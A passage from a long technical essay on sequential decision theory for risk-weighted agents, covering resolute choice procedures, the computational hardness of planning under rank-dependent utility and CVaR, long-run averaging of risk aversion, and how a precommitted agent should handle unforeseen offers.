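Each of these two plans could pay $990 after the fee in a case where the other plans pay less. Together they contain every step of a third plan, "pay, keep B on heads, keep the $300 on tails", so step 2 deletes none of those steps. The agent would never take the long shot, which is worth only a tenth of a cent to it. It foresees that paying the fee leads to the third plan, worth 158.75, so it pays and again loses $10 for nothing.

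Jaffray illustrates this failure in his Example 2, where an agent only partly knows the odds of eight possible events. Each decision in the plan the agent selects belongs to some undominated plan, but the plan as a whole is dominated.

His second procedure, *unlimited cooperation*, prevents this by not letting an agent combine parts of different plans.

1. Build the stock as before.
2. Starting from the end of the tree, let each self pick its favourite continuation from those in the stock.
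3. At each earlier choice point, list the plans from the stock that contain at least one of these later favourites, and pick the best by the real preferences of the self at that point.
4. Continue back to the first choice.

The selected plan comes from the stock, so it is never dominated. When the long shots are available, the first self chooses from this list.

| Plan in the stock | Value before the toss |
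|---|---|
| Keep the ticket, swap after heads | 150 |
| Pay, long shot on heads, keep $300 on tails | 65.15 |
| Pay, keep B on heads, long shot on tails | 8.83 |

The plan the dealer was hoping for is missing from the list, because it isn't in the stock. "Keep the ticket, then keep B" is in the stock, but it is also missing from the list, because the self that faces the swap prefers A. The agent ends up with 150 again. Later selves must be willing to give up their favourites if an earlier self picks a plan without them, but that doesn't guarantee the first self its best plan.

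Jaffray doubted that selves would accept an unlimited sacrifice, so his third procedure, *limited cooperation*, lets each self veto any continuation that falls short of its best available one by more than a fixed amount ε. If ε is $20, the self after heads will veto keeping B, which costs it $25. With these vetoes, the procedure can fail to find a plan. Suppose there are two later selves and the stock has only two plans, one costing the first self $40 and the other costing the second $40. If ε is $30, each self vetoes the plan that costs it $40, and none is left. The agent then has to raise ε, add plans to the stock or give up the guarantee that no self sacrifices more than ε.

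These procedures differ in how much of the agent's attitude to risk they preserve. Under justifiable choice, r determines every choice, though from a smaller set of options. Under the cooperative procedures, r only ranks plans on a shortlist, which is generated using weights that don't depend on r. The limit ε caps how much each self gives up, but a good plan that no weights produced is still missing from the shortlist.

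For an agent that can lock itself in, ε plays the same role as the cost of breaking the lock. If the first self could pick any plan that had survived the vetoes, it would get "B on heads" if ε were at least $25. A lock that cost more than $25 to break would get it the same plan without the later self's goodwill.

### Later compromises

In 2006, Nielsen and Jaffray developed a more practical procedure for rank-dependent utility, the family that includes Buchak's theory. According to Gilbert and Spanjaard, it discards any plan that looks much worse than the best option at some choice point, then selects the remaining plan that is best at the start. It also ensures that no other plan stochastically dominates the selected one, meaning that no other plan gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. In the coin tree, the procedure discards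 "B on heads" if a loss of 25 after heads counts as much worse.

Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard (2012), in *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility*, look for a plan that scores well at the start but gives the agent little incentive to deviate later. They measure how much value a plan loses at each choice point compared with the best option there, weight those losses, and pick the plan whose largest weighted loss is smallest.

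| Plan | Loss before the toss | Loss after heads |
|---|---|---|
| "A on heads" | 18.75 | 0 |
| "B on heads" | 0 | 25 |

With equal weights, this method picks "A on heads". It picks "B on heads" if the later loss counts less than three quarters as much as the earlier one.

Such compromises make sense for an agent that might abandon its plan. An agent with a reliable lock has no reason to compromise. It can commit to the plan that is best at the start and ignore the later losses, but it has to find that plan first.

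### How hard is the exact search?

Jeantet and Spanjaard proved in 2008 that finding the best plan under rank-dependent utility is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists think none exists. The result applies to the worst cases in the whole family of rank-dependent utilities. For some members, such as ordinary expected utility, the best plan is easy to compute.

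Typical cases may also be manageable. Jeantet (2008), in *Décision séquentielle dans l'incertain*, describes a search that avoids scoring most plans. It calculates a ceiling on the value of the plans in each part of the tree and skips any part whose ceiling is below the value of the best plan found so far. In the coin tree, the best available chance of getting at least $100 is 1, from taking A, and the best available chance of getting $300 is ¾, from keeping B. No plan offers both, but a lottery that did would be worth 100 + 0.5625·200 = 212.5, so no plan can be worth more than that. Backward induction can find these best chances because it handles each payoff level separately. The ceiling after paying the dealer $10 is 158.75, so a search that has already found "B on heads" can skip that part of the tree.

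Jeantet tested the method on the game show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where a contestant repeatedly decides whether to answer, use a lifeline or leave with the money. On a version of the tree with 75 million choice points, the search took 2,992 seconds (about 50 minutes) with a convex weighting function like the coin agent's, and 4,026 seconds (about 67 minutes) with a concave one. Because the test used a single, very regular game, it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on the hardest trees.

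Letting the agent randomise between plans can make the best plan easier to compute. Jeantet and Spanjaard (2011), in *Computing rank dependent utility in graphical models for sequential decision problems*, show that for risk-seeking agents, randomising turns the search into a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Randomising doesn't help the coin agent, because if r is convex, a random mixture of two plans never scores higher than the better of the two. The agent still has to find the best single plan.

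The amount of computation also depends on the number of different prizes. When r is convex, the best plan also maximises expected utility for at least one utility function, but the agent doesn't know which one beforehand. The agent can therefore try many utility functions, run backward induction with each, and compare the resulting plans using its real r. Suppose there are 30 two-way choice points on separate branches, which gives about a billion plans, and the only prizes are $0, $100 and $300. With u($0) = 0 and u($300) = 1, the agent has only u($100) to vary. As u($100) rises from 0 to 1, the best option at each choice point changes at most once, so the agent has at most 31 plans to compare. With five different prizes, there are three utilities to vary and up to 4,526 plans to compare. With 32 prizes, the agent may have to compare all billion.

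All of this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. An agent that dislikes unknown odds may be unable to score even one plan quickly. Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard (2011), in *Resolute Choice in Sequential Decision Problems with Multiple Priors*, study agents that consider a set of possible probabilities and judge each plan by its lowest expected utility across the set. They prove that calculating this value for a single plan is NP-hard. By contrast, the coin agent can easily score any one plan by multiplying out the probabilities and putting the payoffs in order.

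### A rule that is easier to compute

An agent can violate independence without facing such a hard search. Gilbert and Spanjaard prove that the best plan can be found in polynomial time under weighted expected utility, which can produce the Allais choices. They believe theirs was the first such result for a rule of this kind. The rule gives each outcome x a value v(x) and a positive weight w(x), and a lottery with probabilities p(x) is worth

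V = Σ p(x)·w(x)·v(x) / Σ p(x)·w(x)

Suppose an agent values outcomes in dollars, and gives $0 and $100 a weight of 2.5 and $300 a weight of 1. It values A alone at 100 and B alone at 85.71, so it prefers A. Before the toss, it values "A on heads" at 157.14 and "B on heads" at 163.64, so it prefers "B on heads". The coin agent's preference reverses in the same way.

One way to find its best plan, known as Dinkelbach's method, is to keep guessing V and improving the guess.

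1. Start with the value of any plan, such as 157.14 for "A on heads".
2. Score each outcome as its weight times the amount by which it exceeds the guess. With this guess, $0 scores −392.86, $100 scores −142.86 and $300 scores 142.86.
3. Run ordinary backward induction on these scores. After heads, A scores −142.86 and B averages −125, so the method selects B.
4. Use the new plan's value, 163.64, as the next guess, and repeat until the value stops rising. Here, B wins again and the method stops.

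This works because the guess depends on the whole tree, including tails. That single number contains all the information the later calculation needs about the other branch. Gilbert and Spanjaard's program took 73 seconds on a version of the game show with about 80 million nodes. Another method, which they prove always runs in polynomial time, took 104 seconds.

The agent would still need a lock, because it still values A above B after heads. The coin agent would also have to replace its r(p) = p² to use this rule, and the two rules disagree about other lotteries. It would be rewriting its risk preferences to make planning easier, though not to fit expected utility theory.

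### Keeping a running total

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a much more widely used measure of risk, and it allows a similar shortcut. CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is ½, B has a CVaR of $0, because the worst half of its outcomes pay nothing. When α is ¾, B has a CVaR of $100, because a third of the worst three quarters pay $300. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

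CVaR belongs to the rank-dependent family. Its r is zero for probabilities up to 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. With α = ½, CVaR produces the same reversal as the coin agent's r. On their own, A is worth 100 and B is worth 0, but before the toss "A on heads" is worth 100 and "B on heads" is worth 150.

The shortcut comes from another way of writing the measure. If X is the total payoff, then

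CVaR = max over z of { z − (1/α)·E[max(z − X, 0)] }

Here z is a target, and max(z − X, 0) is the amount by which the payoff falls short of it. Once z is fixed, the only thing left to minimise is an ordinary average, the expected shortfall, so backward induction works again. To calculate the shortfall, the agent needs to know how much it has already received. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, use this idea for Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. They show that adding extra information to the state turns the problem into an ordinary one of the same kind. (Average value at risk is another name for CVaR, and they work with costs instead of rewards.)

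Suppose a first coin pays $200 on tails and nothing on heads. Either way, the agent then chooses between A, a sure $100, and B, an even chance of $300 or nothing. The agent wants to maximise CVaR with α = ½. The possible totals are $0, $100, $200, $300 and $500, and these are the only targets it has to try.

| Target z | Best choice with $0 so far | Best choice with $200 so far | Expected shortfall | z − 2 × shortfall |
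|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Either | Either | 0 | 0 |
| $100 | A | Either | 0 | 100 |
| $200 | Either | Either | 50 | 100 |
| $300 | B | A | 75 | 150 |
| $500 | B | B | 250 | 0 |

With a target of $300 and nothing so far, A always falls $200 short, while B falls $300 short half the time, or $150 on average, so B is better. With $200 already received, A reaches the target exactly, while B falls $100 short half the time, so A is better. The best plan is therefore to choose B after heads and A after tails, which is worth 150. Applying CVaR separately at each choice would select A both times, for a plan worth only 100.

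The memory needed is small if the payments are in whole dollars. Over 30 rounds that each pay from $0 to $100, the total can take at most 3,001 values, while there are 101³⁰ possible payment histories. If payments were not restricted to whole dollars, the total could take far more values, and the agent might have to round it.

A running total doesn't remove the temptation to deviate. If the agent receives nothing in the first round and then picks a new target, it will settle on $100 and take A. To avoid this, it must also remember its original target of $300, which makes it work much like a rule that reads the history.

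The coin agent can't use this shortcut directly. Its r(p) = p² is equivalent to averaging CVaR over all α from 0 to 1, with weights proportional to α. B's CVaR is zero up to α = ½ and 300·(α − ½)/α above that, so the weighted average is 75, as before. Each level of α can have a different best target, so the agent would have to search over many targets at once.

### Corrections to a popular shortcut

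Because a running total can take so many values, many researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, instead stored the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this method can select the wrong plan, however finely it divides the risk levels.

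The method treats the worst outcomes as chosen by an imaginary adversary. An example is the original coin tree, with a choice only after heads, but with tails paying $150 instead of $300. With α = ½, the adversary decides how much of the worst half comes from heads and how much from tails.

- If the agent has settled on A, the adversary takes the whole worst half from heads, for an average of 100.
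- If the agent has settled on B, the adversary takes half of it from B's losses and half from tails, for an average of 75.

The best plan is "A on heads", worth $100. But the popular method makes the adversary divide up the worst half first, then lets the agent respond. The adversary's best division is then three quarters from heads and one quarter from tails. The worst three quarters of the heads outcomes average $100 under either option, so the method gives ¾·$100 + ¼·$150 = $112.50, which is more than any plan in the tree is worth. The method also rates A and B equally after heads, so it may pick B and leave the agent with $75.

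Hau and colleagues found the same error in several published algorithms, including one for motion planning in automated vehicles. The method gives correct answers when evaluating a fixed plan, because the adversary then correctly moves second. Hau and colleagues think this is why earlier researchers missed the problem. Methods that store a running total, such as Bäuerle and Ott's, are unaffected. Storing the risk level also works, with some corrections, for a simpler measure called value at risk, which is the cutoff for the worst fraction of outcomes rather than their average.

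*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failures to what it calls the CVaR evaluation gap, the difference between the value the method calculates for a policy and the policy's true CVaR. In the example above, the gap is 12.5 if the agent takes A and 37.5 if it takes B.

Other recent work starts with risk measures that suit backward induction. Wang and Delage (2025), in *Planning And Learning In Average Risk-aware Mdps*, give planning and learning algorithms for tasks that continue indefinitely, and prove that they converge to the best policy. The algorithms use dynamic risk measures, which apply caution at every step instead of once to the total. In the original coin tree, with $300 on tails, a step-by-step CVaR with α = ½ first values heads at $100 with A and $0 with B. It then averages the worst half of the toss, which is heads, so it values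 "A on heads" at $100 and "B on heads" at $0. CVaR applied once to the whole tree values them at $100 and $150. The step-by-step agent prefers A both before and after the toss, so it can plan by backward induction and needs no lock. However, an agent that started with CVaR over the whole tree would have to change its risk preferences to become a step-by-step agent.

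## Does a lifelong plan leave the risk attitude any effect?

An agent that expects to choose between A and B many times can treat each offer as its own decision tree, or put all the offers into one large tree and make a single plan. The coin agent's choices depend on which it does. Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that a resolute agent should use the large tree, and that risk-weighted expected utility then no longer recommends caution about small gambles.

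Thoma's main example is a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson described in 1963. Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and have about a 0.04% chance of losing money overall. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the hundred bets must also refuse the hundred.

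Risk-weighted theory allows both of the colleague's answers, which seems to count in its favour. But Thoma points out that people repeatedly face bets of this kind, one at a time. Decision theorists commonly hold that an agent should include in a decision problem anything that could change its choice. Future bets could change the choice of a resolute agent with the colleague's preferences, so such an agent has no good reason to consider today's bet alone.

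### Repeating the choice between A and B

For the coin agent, swapping A for B is exactly Samuelson's bet, because B pays either $200 more than A or $100 less. Suppose the agent faces the choice several times, with a fresh coin for each B, and learns the results only at the end. Two Bs pay $0, $300 or $600 in total, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The chance of at least $300 is ¾ and the chance of $600 is ¼, so under r(p) = p² two Bs are worth

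300·(¾)² + 300·(¼)² = 187.50

With three Bs, the chances of at least $300, $600 and $900 are ⅞, ½ and ⅛, so they are worth

300·(⅞)² + 300·(½)² + 300·(⅛)² = 309.375

| Offers | A every time | B every time | B, per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 200 | 187.50 | 93.75 |
| 3 | 300 | 309.38 | 103.13 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,235.70 | 123.57 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 14,154.77 | 141.55 |

The agent switches to B at three offers. Mixing the two options doesn't help, since one A and two Bs are worth only 287.50.

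If a plan has probability p of reaching some total, p² is the probability that two independent runs would both reach it, so the agent values the plan at the average of the lower of two runs. With a single B, the lower run pays $300 only if both runs win, which happens a quarter of the time, so B is worth 75. The gamble improves with a hundred Bs because both runs will probably end up near the average of $15,000, and the lower one averages $14,154.77.

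The average total grows in proportion to the number of gambles, n, but the typical gap between two runs grows only with √n, because wins and losses partly cancel out. So the deduction for risk becomes small compared with the total. If a gamble beats a sure payment by m on average and has standard deviation σ, this agent starts to prefer the gamble at roughly n = σ²/(π·m²) repetitions. For B, m is 50 and σ is 150, so n is about 2.9.

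An agent without a lock would take A all hundred times, because A is better whenever it considers only the choice in front of it. Before the first offer, it would pay up to $4,154.77 to bind itself to B throughout. (Thoma gives this figure as $4,004.56, but the exact sum is slightly higher.)

If the agent sees each result before its next choice, it can also base later choices on earlier results. Thoma mentions plans that stop gambling once wealth falls below some level. With three offers, the coin agent does better to stop after a win. The plan "choose B until it pays, then take A" is worth $310.94, and no plan is worth more. A first win makes the agent certain of a decent total, and r(p) = p² gives the most weight to chances near certainty. The risk attitude still affects what the agent does, but the best plan is worth only $1.56 more than always choosing B.

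### A general result

Armstrong's *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009) proves that this convergence doesn't depend on the particular function r. Here is how the proof applies to a hundred offers of A or B.

1. Choosing B every time is worth $14,154.77.
2. Each A lowers the average total by $50, so a plan with k As averages $15,000 − 50k.
3. An agent that does not love risk never values a plan above its average.
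4. A plan with 17 or more As is therefore worth at most $14,150, which is less than choosing B every time.

So the best fixed plan contains at most 16 As. With 10,000 offers, the limit is 169, or 1.7% of the choices. If the agent can adjust its choices as results come in, similar limits apply to the average number of As.

The theorem covers any long series of independent gambles whose payoffs are added together, if each gamble's average gain is at least some fixed positive amount and its standard deviation is below a fixed limit. The agent must not be risk-seeking, and must value a lottery at close to its average whenever the standard deviation is a small enough fraction of that average. The coin agent qualifies because its deduction for risk is always less than one standard deviation. With enough gambles, such an agent must accept gambles that together provide nearly all of the average gain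 on offer.

After comments from readers, Armstrong stressed that the utility function has to be fixed in advance, because the standard deviation is measured in units of utility. A lottery with a 99.999% chance of £1 has an enormous standard deviation if the agent regards missing out as ten billion times as bad as winning is good.

The other gambles don't have to resemble the one at hand. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves that a risk-weighted agent with a continuous r will prefer whichever of two options has the higher average value if a long enough series of other gambles follows either one.

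Even one other risk can be enough to stop the risk attitude from affecting a choice. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) studies people whose wealth is already uncertain when someone offers them a small bet. Suppose the coin agent's other wealth follows a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal bell curve. By the paper's formula, if the standard deviation of that wealth is at least about $294, B gives at least as good a chance as A of reaching any given level of total wealth. Any agent that prefers better chances of more money would then choose B, however cautious its r makes it. The argument requires only that the agent counts its other wealth when it evaluates the bet, not that it uses resolute choice.

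### Where the risk attitude survives

An agent's risk attitude can still decide a single large choice, even when its plan averages over many smaller ones. Suppose the agent expects a hundred ordinary offers and one choice between $10,000 for sure and an even chance of $30,000 or nothing. Considered alone, the sure $10,000 is worth $2,500 more to the agent than the gamble. In a plan that also takes the ordinary gamble, B, a hundred times, it is still worth about $2,077 more. The agent would need about 3,500 ordinary gambles in its plan before it preferred the large one. That number grows with the square of the large choice's stakes, so prizes ten times larger would require about 350,000.

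The averaging can also be very slow when the gamble's advantage is small. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for sure with a 1% chance of curing 101 people, and says that an agent with r(p) = p² will prefer the gamble once it faces the choice at least 11 times. That figure can't be right, because 11 gambles have only about a 10% chance of curing anyone, and this agent values them at about 1.1 cures, while the sure option gives 11. The formula above gives about 321,000 repetitions. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's conclusion that risk aversion can persist in the long run.

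Correlated gambles may never average out. If one coin decides every B, then n Bs pay either $300n or nothing. The agent values them at $75n, so A remains better however large n is. Weaker correlation can have the same effect. Suppose B wins 90% of the time in good conditions and 10% of the time in bad ones, the two conditions are equally likely, and the same condition holds throughout. Each B considered alone still has an even chance of winning. But over many offers the average payoff will be close to either $270 or $30, which the agent values at 30 + ¼·240 = $90. If it can't find out which condition holds, it should take A every time. Many copies of a program could be in this position if they all relied on the same forecast.

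Compounding gains break the pattern in a different way. Suppose each gamble multiplies the agent's entire wealth by 1.6 or 0.5, with equal chances, and the safe option leaves its wealth unchanged. Starting from $100, a hundred gambles lead to an average of about $13,150, but the coin agent values the hundred gambles at less than $6. Most of that average comes from rare runs with far more wins than losses, and the lower of two independent runs is hardly ever one of these.

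The calculation uses the fact that the lower of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product. If M is the multiplier in one round, n rounds starting from wealth W are therefore worth at most

W·(E[√M])²ⁿ

Here E[√M] is 0.986, so the bound shrinks by almost 3% a round. For large n, the bound also gives the correct growth rate. So in the long run, the coin agent ranks compounding gambles the way an expected utility maximiser with square-root utility would.

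The coin agent and the growth-maximising agent of *On The Independence Axiom* disagree about a gamble that multiplies wealth by 2 or 0.4 each round. The coin agent accepts it if there are enough rounds, but the growth-maximising agent refuses because typical wealth shrinks by about 11% a round.

### Planning over shorter horizons

A defender of risk-weighted theory could let the agent plan for less than its whole life. An agent that plans one offer at a time will still take A, so Thoma's argument doesn't change its choice. Many people seem to evaluate gambles one at a time. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, in which 71% turned down a hypothetical gamble with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500.

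Thoma objects that if the agent may choose any horizon, the theory permits almost anything. The coin agent can take A by planning one or two offers at a time, or B by planning three at a time. Its function r then no longer describes a steady attitude to risk. This objection is weaker for software, because a developer can fix both the horizon and the moment from which the agent judges each plan in the code. The agent's behaviour would then be predictable, though it would depend on the horizon as well as on r.

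Separate plans can still produce a bad combined result when the horizon is fixed. Suppose someone offers the coin agent the same choice between two tickets three times, with independent draws.

- The steady ticket has a 92% chance of winning $100 and an 8% chance of losing $200.
- The long shot has a 40% chance of winning $300 and otherwise pays nothing.

An agent that plans one choice at a time values the steady ticket at −200 + 0.92²·300 = 53.92 and the long shot at 0.4²·300 = 48, so it takes three steady tickets.

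| Chance that the total is at least | Three steady tickets | Three long shots |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 98.2% | 100% |
| $300 | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| $600 | 0% | 35.2% |
| $900 | 0% | 6.4% |

The long shots give a better chance of reaching each of these totals. The coin agent would never choose the three steady tickets over the three long shots if offered both bundles directly. Short plans have led the agent to a plainly worse lottery, though not to a sure loss, since the steady tickets could win while all the long shots fail.

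Real people make this kind of mistake. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) gave participants pairs of choices for real money, and 28% picked a combination that was worse in this way than another they could have picked.

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that, under mild conditions, an agent that chooses separately between independent gambles avoids the problem only if it always values two gambles together at the sum of their separate values. The coin agent doesn't, because it values one B at 75 but two at 187.50 rather than 150.

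An agent with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−x/100) passes the test. It values one B at a sure $64.46 and a hundred independent Bs at exactly a hundred times that, so it prefers A at any horizon. Armstrong's theorem doesn't cover this agent because the amount it deducts for risk grows as fast as the total. The agent maximises expected utility, but *Monotone additive statistics* shows that an agent can also average several such valuations with different degrees of caution. This average still adds up across independent gambles but violates the independence axiom. An agent that used it could still need a lock in some decision trees, and its caution about small gambles would not diminish as they accumulated. The coin agent could adopt such a rule only by rewriting its risk preferences.

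### Accepting the result

The defender could instead accept that a resolute agent will gamble on small stakes. Thoma thinks this leaves little reason to prefer risk-weighted theory, since many of the examples that motivated it involve small, everyday risks and expected utility theory is simpler. Wilkinson replies that a more cautious r can still support caution in those examples. With r(p) = p⁴, for instance, the agent keeps choosing A until it expects ten offers, compared with three under r(p) = p². For any finite number of offers, some r is cautious enough for the agent to keep choosing A. People who turn down small gambles while expecting many more may be more averse to risk than r(p) = p² suggests.

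Wilkinson also argues that it matters most for a theory to be right about rare, large risks, such as when a political leader decides whether to start a war or an elderly philanthropist decides where to leave a fortune. Two theories that disagree about these choices are not interchangeable, even if they agree about everyday ones. This reply seems right to me about large risks, but it concedes the everyday cases.

 

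### Which agents end up in the same place

Binding and rewriting lead to nearly the same behaviour if an agent like the coin agent faces many small, independent gambles whose payoffs add up, and binds itself to one plan for all of them. Suppose it is offered A or B three times. Rewriting to r(p) = p would cost the original agent $25 per offer, or $75 in total, if each choice is counted separately. If the three choices are counted as one plan, the total falls to $1.56 when the agent sees the results along the way, and to zero when it doesn't.

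Precommitment and rewriting lead to different choices when the agent's gambles are correlated or compounding, when its plans are short, or when one choice is much larger than the rest. Suppose an agent faces a hundred ordinary offers and one choice between a sure $10,000 and an even chance of $30,000. An agent bound by precommitment gambles on most of the ordinary offers but takes the sure $10,000, while its rewritten successor also takes the gamble for $30,000.

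## What happens when a choice arises that the plan did not foresee?

An agent can plan its responses to a hundred offers together only if it can list the offers in advance, which it usually can't do outside textbook examples. A stranger may offer it something it never considered, or it may discover that it misread the terms of its own ticket. An agent without a lock reconsiders its options, but a locked agent's plan doesn't cover the new situation, so what it does depends on how its programmer built the lock.

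The coin agent, having bound itself to "B on heads", could meet any of these surprises:

- A new option. After heads, someone offers to buy B at a price the agent never thought about.
- A new chance event. The agent learns that something besides heads or tails could have happened.
- A correction about a branch that did not occur. After heads, the agent learns that tails would not have paid $300.

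An agent can lose money when it faces a choice its plan did not cover. By the standard of *Money-Pump Arguments*, such a loss does not by itself show that the agent's preferences are incoherent, because the agent did not know the sequence of choices in advance. The agent's fallback rule still matters, because it determines how much the agent gives up in these cases. A dealer who knows the rule may also be able to exploit it, even if the agent anticipates the dealer.

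### An offer the agent never considered

Suppose the coin lands heads and a stranger offers the agent x dollars for B. The lock still prevents a swap for A, so the agent can only sell B or keep it.

Under a literal rule, the agent keeps B whatever x is, and would turn down even a million dollars, because its plan is "B on heads" and has no exceptions.

Under a local rule, the agent compares only what it can still get. B is worth $75 to the agent at this point, so it sells B for any price above that.

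Under a whole-tree rule, the agent works out which plan it would have chosen before the toss if it had known about the offer. Selling B on heads would have meant $300 on tails and x on heads. For x up to $300, that is worth

x + ¼·(300 − x) = 75 + ¾·x

This is more than the 168.75 of "B on heads" only if x is above $125.

The local rule does the most harm when the offer is low. Judged from before the toss, selling B for $80 leaves the agent with a plan worth 135, which is 33.75 less than keeping B. The harm from the literal rule grows as the offer rises. By the same measure, turning down $200 leaves the agent 56.25 worse off than accepting it, and turning down $1,000 leaves it 306.25 worse off.

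Each way of holding to the plan implies one of these rules, so a programmer who never thought about unforeseen choices will still have chosen a rule by accident.

| How the agent holds to "B on heads" | Payments it accepts for B |
|---|---|
| Executor with a stored plan | None |
| Deleted key, if the sale needs no key | Above $75 |
| Deposit of D dollars | Above $75, or above $75 + D if the holder treats the sale as a breach |
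| Reads the history | Above $125 |
| Edited to r(p) = p | Above $150 |

The $125 figure applies only if the offer was certain to follow heads, and the stranger might easily not have come. If an offer of x follows heads with probability π, the best plan before the toss is to accept it only if x is above 150 − 25π dollars. The threshold is $125 for an offer that was certain, $137.50 for one that had an even chance, and almost $150 for a very unlikely one. An unlikely offer barely changes the overall lottery, so the agent gives nearly the same weight to the small extra chance of getting x as to the small lost chance of getting $300. It therefore comes close to comparing x with B's average, which is $150.

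When the prizes are larger, treating a surprise as unlikely can make the agent refuse a gamble it would otherwise take. Suppose there was a 1% chance that, after heads, the stranger would offer to exchange B for either a sure $301 or an even chance of $10,000. Under the local rule, the agent values the gamble at 2,500 and takes it. Under the whole-tree rule, planning to take the $301 is worth 169.88 before the toss and planning to gamble is worth 168.81, so the agent takes the $301. Before the toss, it had only a 1 in 400 chance of winning the $10,000, and r(p) = p² gives such a small chance almost no weight. If the same choice had been certain to follow heads, the agent would have gambled. The agent's risk preferences don't determine how to treat an offer it never considered, so the programmer has to decide.

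### Exception clauses

A programmer who finds the literal rule too rigid might add an exception that lets the executor score any unlisted option from scratch. This exception brings back the local rule, and a dealer can use it to bring back the money pump.

The plan lists "swap for A" and rules it out, so the dealer instead offers the agent a "$100 cash settlement" for B. The executor finds no entry for this in the plan, scores the settlement at 100 and B at 75, and sells. An offer of $76 would also have worked, because the lock stops the agent from swapping B for A. Without the lock, the agent could make that swap and would never sell B for less than $100.

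The agent may be unable to prevent this even if it knows all of it before the toss. If it expects the dealer to offer $76, it values its ticket at 75 + ¾·76 = 132. It would pay up to $36.75 for a ticket with the same prizes and no loophole, although it could have kept B for free by following its plan. Since it knows the whole sequence, this is a proper money pump. The dealer can charge nearly twice the original maximum of $18.75, so a lock with a loophole is worse for the agent than no lock.

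The programmer could try to define "new" more carefully. Matching options by what they pay rather than by what the dealer calls them would block the $100 settlement, but the dealer could offer $99 or $101. Ruling out everything that pays no more than A would still allow offers between $100 and $125. An agent that sells for $101 still gives up $18, judged from before the toss.

The whole-tree rule closes the gap because it applies whether or not an option is new. An agent that uses it turns down $100 for B however the offer is described. For sure payments, the programmer can get the same protection by storing the instruction "sell B for more than $125" with the plan. The executor then needs no record of what tails would have paid. But that threshold doesn't help if the stranger offers a gamble, or a good the programmer never priced.

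### Corrections about what tails would have paid

Suppose the agent uses the whole-tree rule with no other lock, so it could still swap B for A. After heads, it receives a message that tails would have paid nothing. If the message is true, "A on heads" was the better plan (25 versus 18.75), and the agent should swap.

The agent therefore needs accurate information about a branch that never happened. It can't check later, because nobody has to pay out on tails any more. A dealer who wants the agent to give up B also has a reason to lie about tails. The agent gives up 18.75 if it believes a false message and 6.25 if it ignores a true one. The first mistake loses three times as much, so the agent should swap only if it is more than 75% confident that the message is true. Saving a signed copy of the ticket's terms before the toss would help the agent check the message.

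Agents that use the other rules can ignore the message. Whatever it contains, the agent keeps B under the literal rule and would choose A under the local rule.

The agent again has to decide how to fit the discovery into the tree. Suppose that before the toss it had given a 1% chance to tails paying nothing, and had planned what to do if it learned this after heads. Judged before the toss, a plan to keep B in that case is worth 166.51, and a plan to swap B for A is worth 166.14. So an agent that treats the discovery as an unlikely event in the original tree keeps B, while one that treats it as a correction to the tree swaps.

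A distinction by two philosophers helps here. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, sort what an agent learns by whether it planned to learn it and whether it had already considered the possibility. Seeing the coin land heads is planned and familiar. Finding out about tails is unplanned, though the possibility may be familiar. The stranger's offer is both unplanned and unfamiliar. A programmer could use these categories to decide when the agent should draw a new tree. Planned learning, such as seeing heads, would only move the agent along the old one, while unplanned learning would make it start again with the corrected facts, as though it had known them before the toss. If it also started again after seeing heads, it would be back to the local rule and would want A. (How far an agent should ignore what it has learned is a central question for theories of updateless choice.)

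### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson call an agent aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in its decision without further evidence or reflection. Their main example is a conservationist in Australia who considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She wonders whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. She knows perfectly well what pests are, so what she lacks is not a concept. (In the real case, in the 1920s, the moth destroyed the cactus, but some other introductions of this kind went badly.)

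Awareness can grow by expansion or by refinement. Someone deciding whether to rent or buy a flat might consider only whether the rent will rise. If they then realise that the landlord might sell, they add a new possibility, which is expansion. Realising that interest rates might change is refinement, because it splits each possibility they had already considered into finer ones.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) works out how beliefs might change when this happens. In its framework, a state of the world specifies what every available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence adds five states, for a total of nine. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four states into two, for a total of eight. An agent can also discover a new link between an act and a consequence it had thought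 that act could not have. The correction about tails is like this for an agent that was sure tails would pay.

Their rule for beliefs, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. If the agent thought heads and tails equally likely, and then discovers a third possibility with a 40% chance, it gives heads and tails 30% each. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which the agent rules possibilities out and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

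The coin agent can use this rule without changing its attitude to risk. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), a companion paper by Karni and Vierø, shows that the result does not depend on expected utility. The agent needs only to attach definite probabilities to outcomes, prefer better chances of better prizes, and meet some consistency conditions. One of these conditions is that discoveries do not change how the agent ranks familiar lotteries, so its r stays the same.

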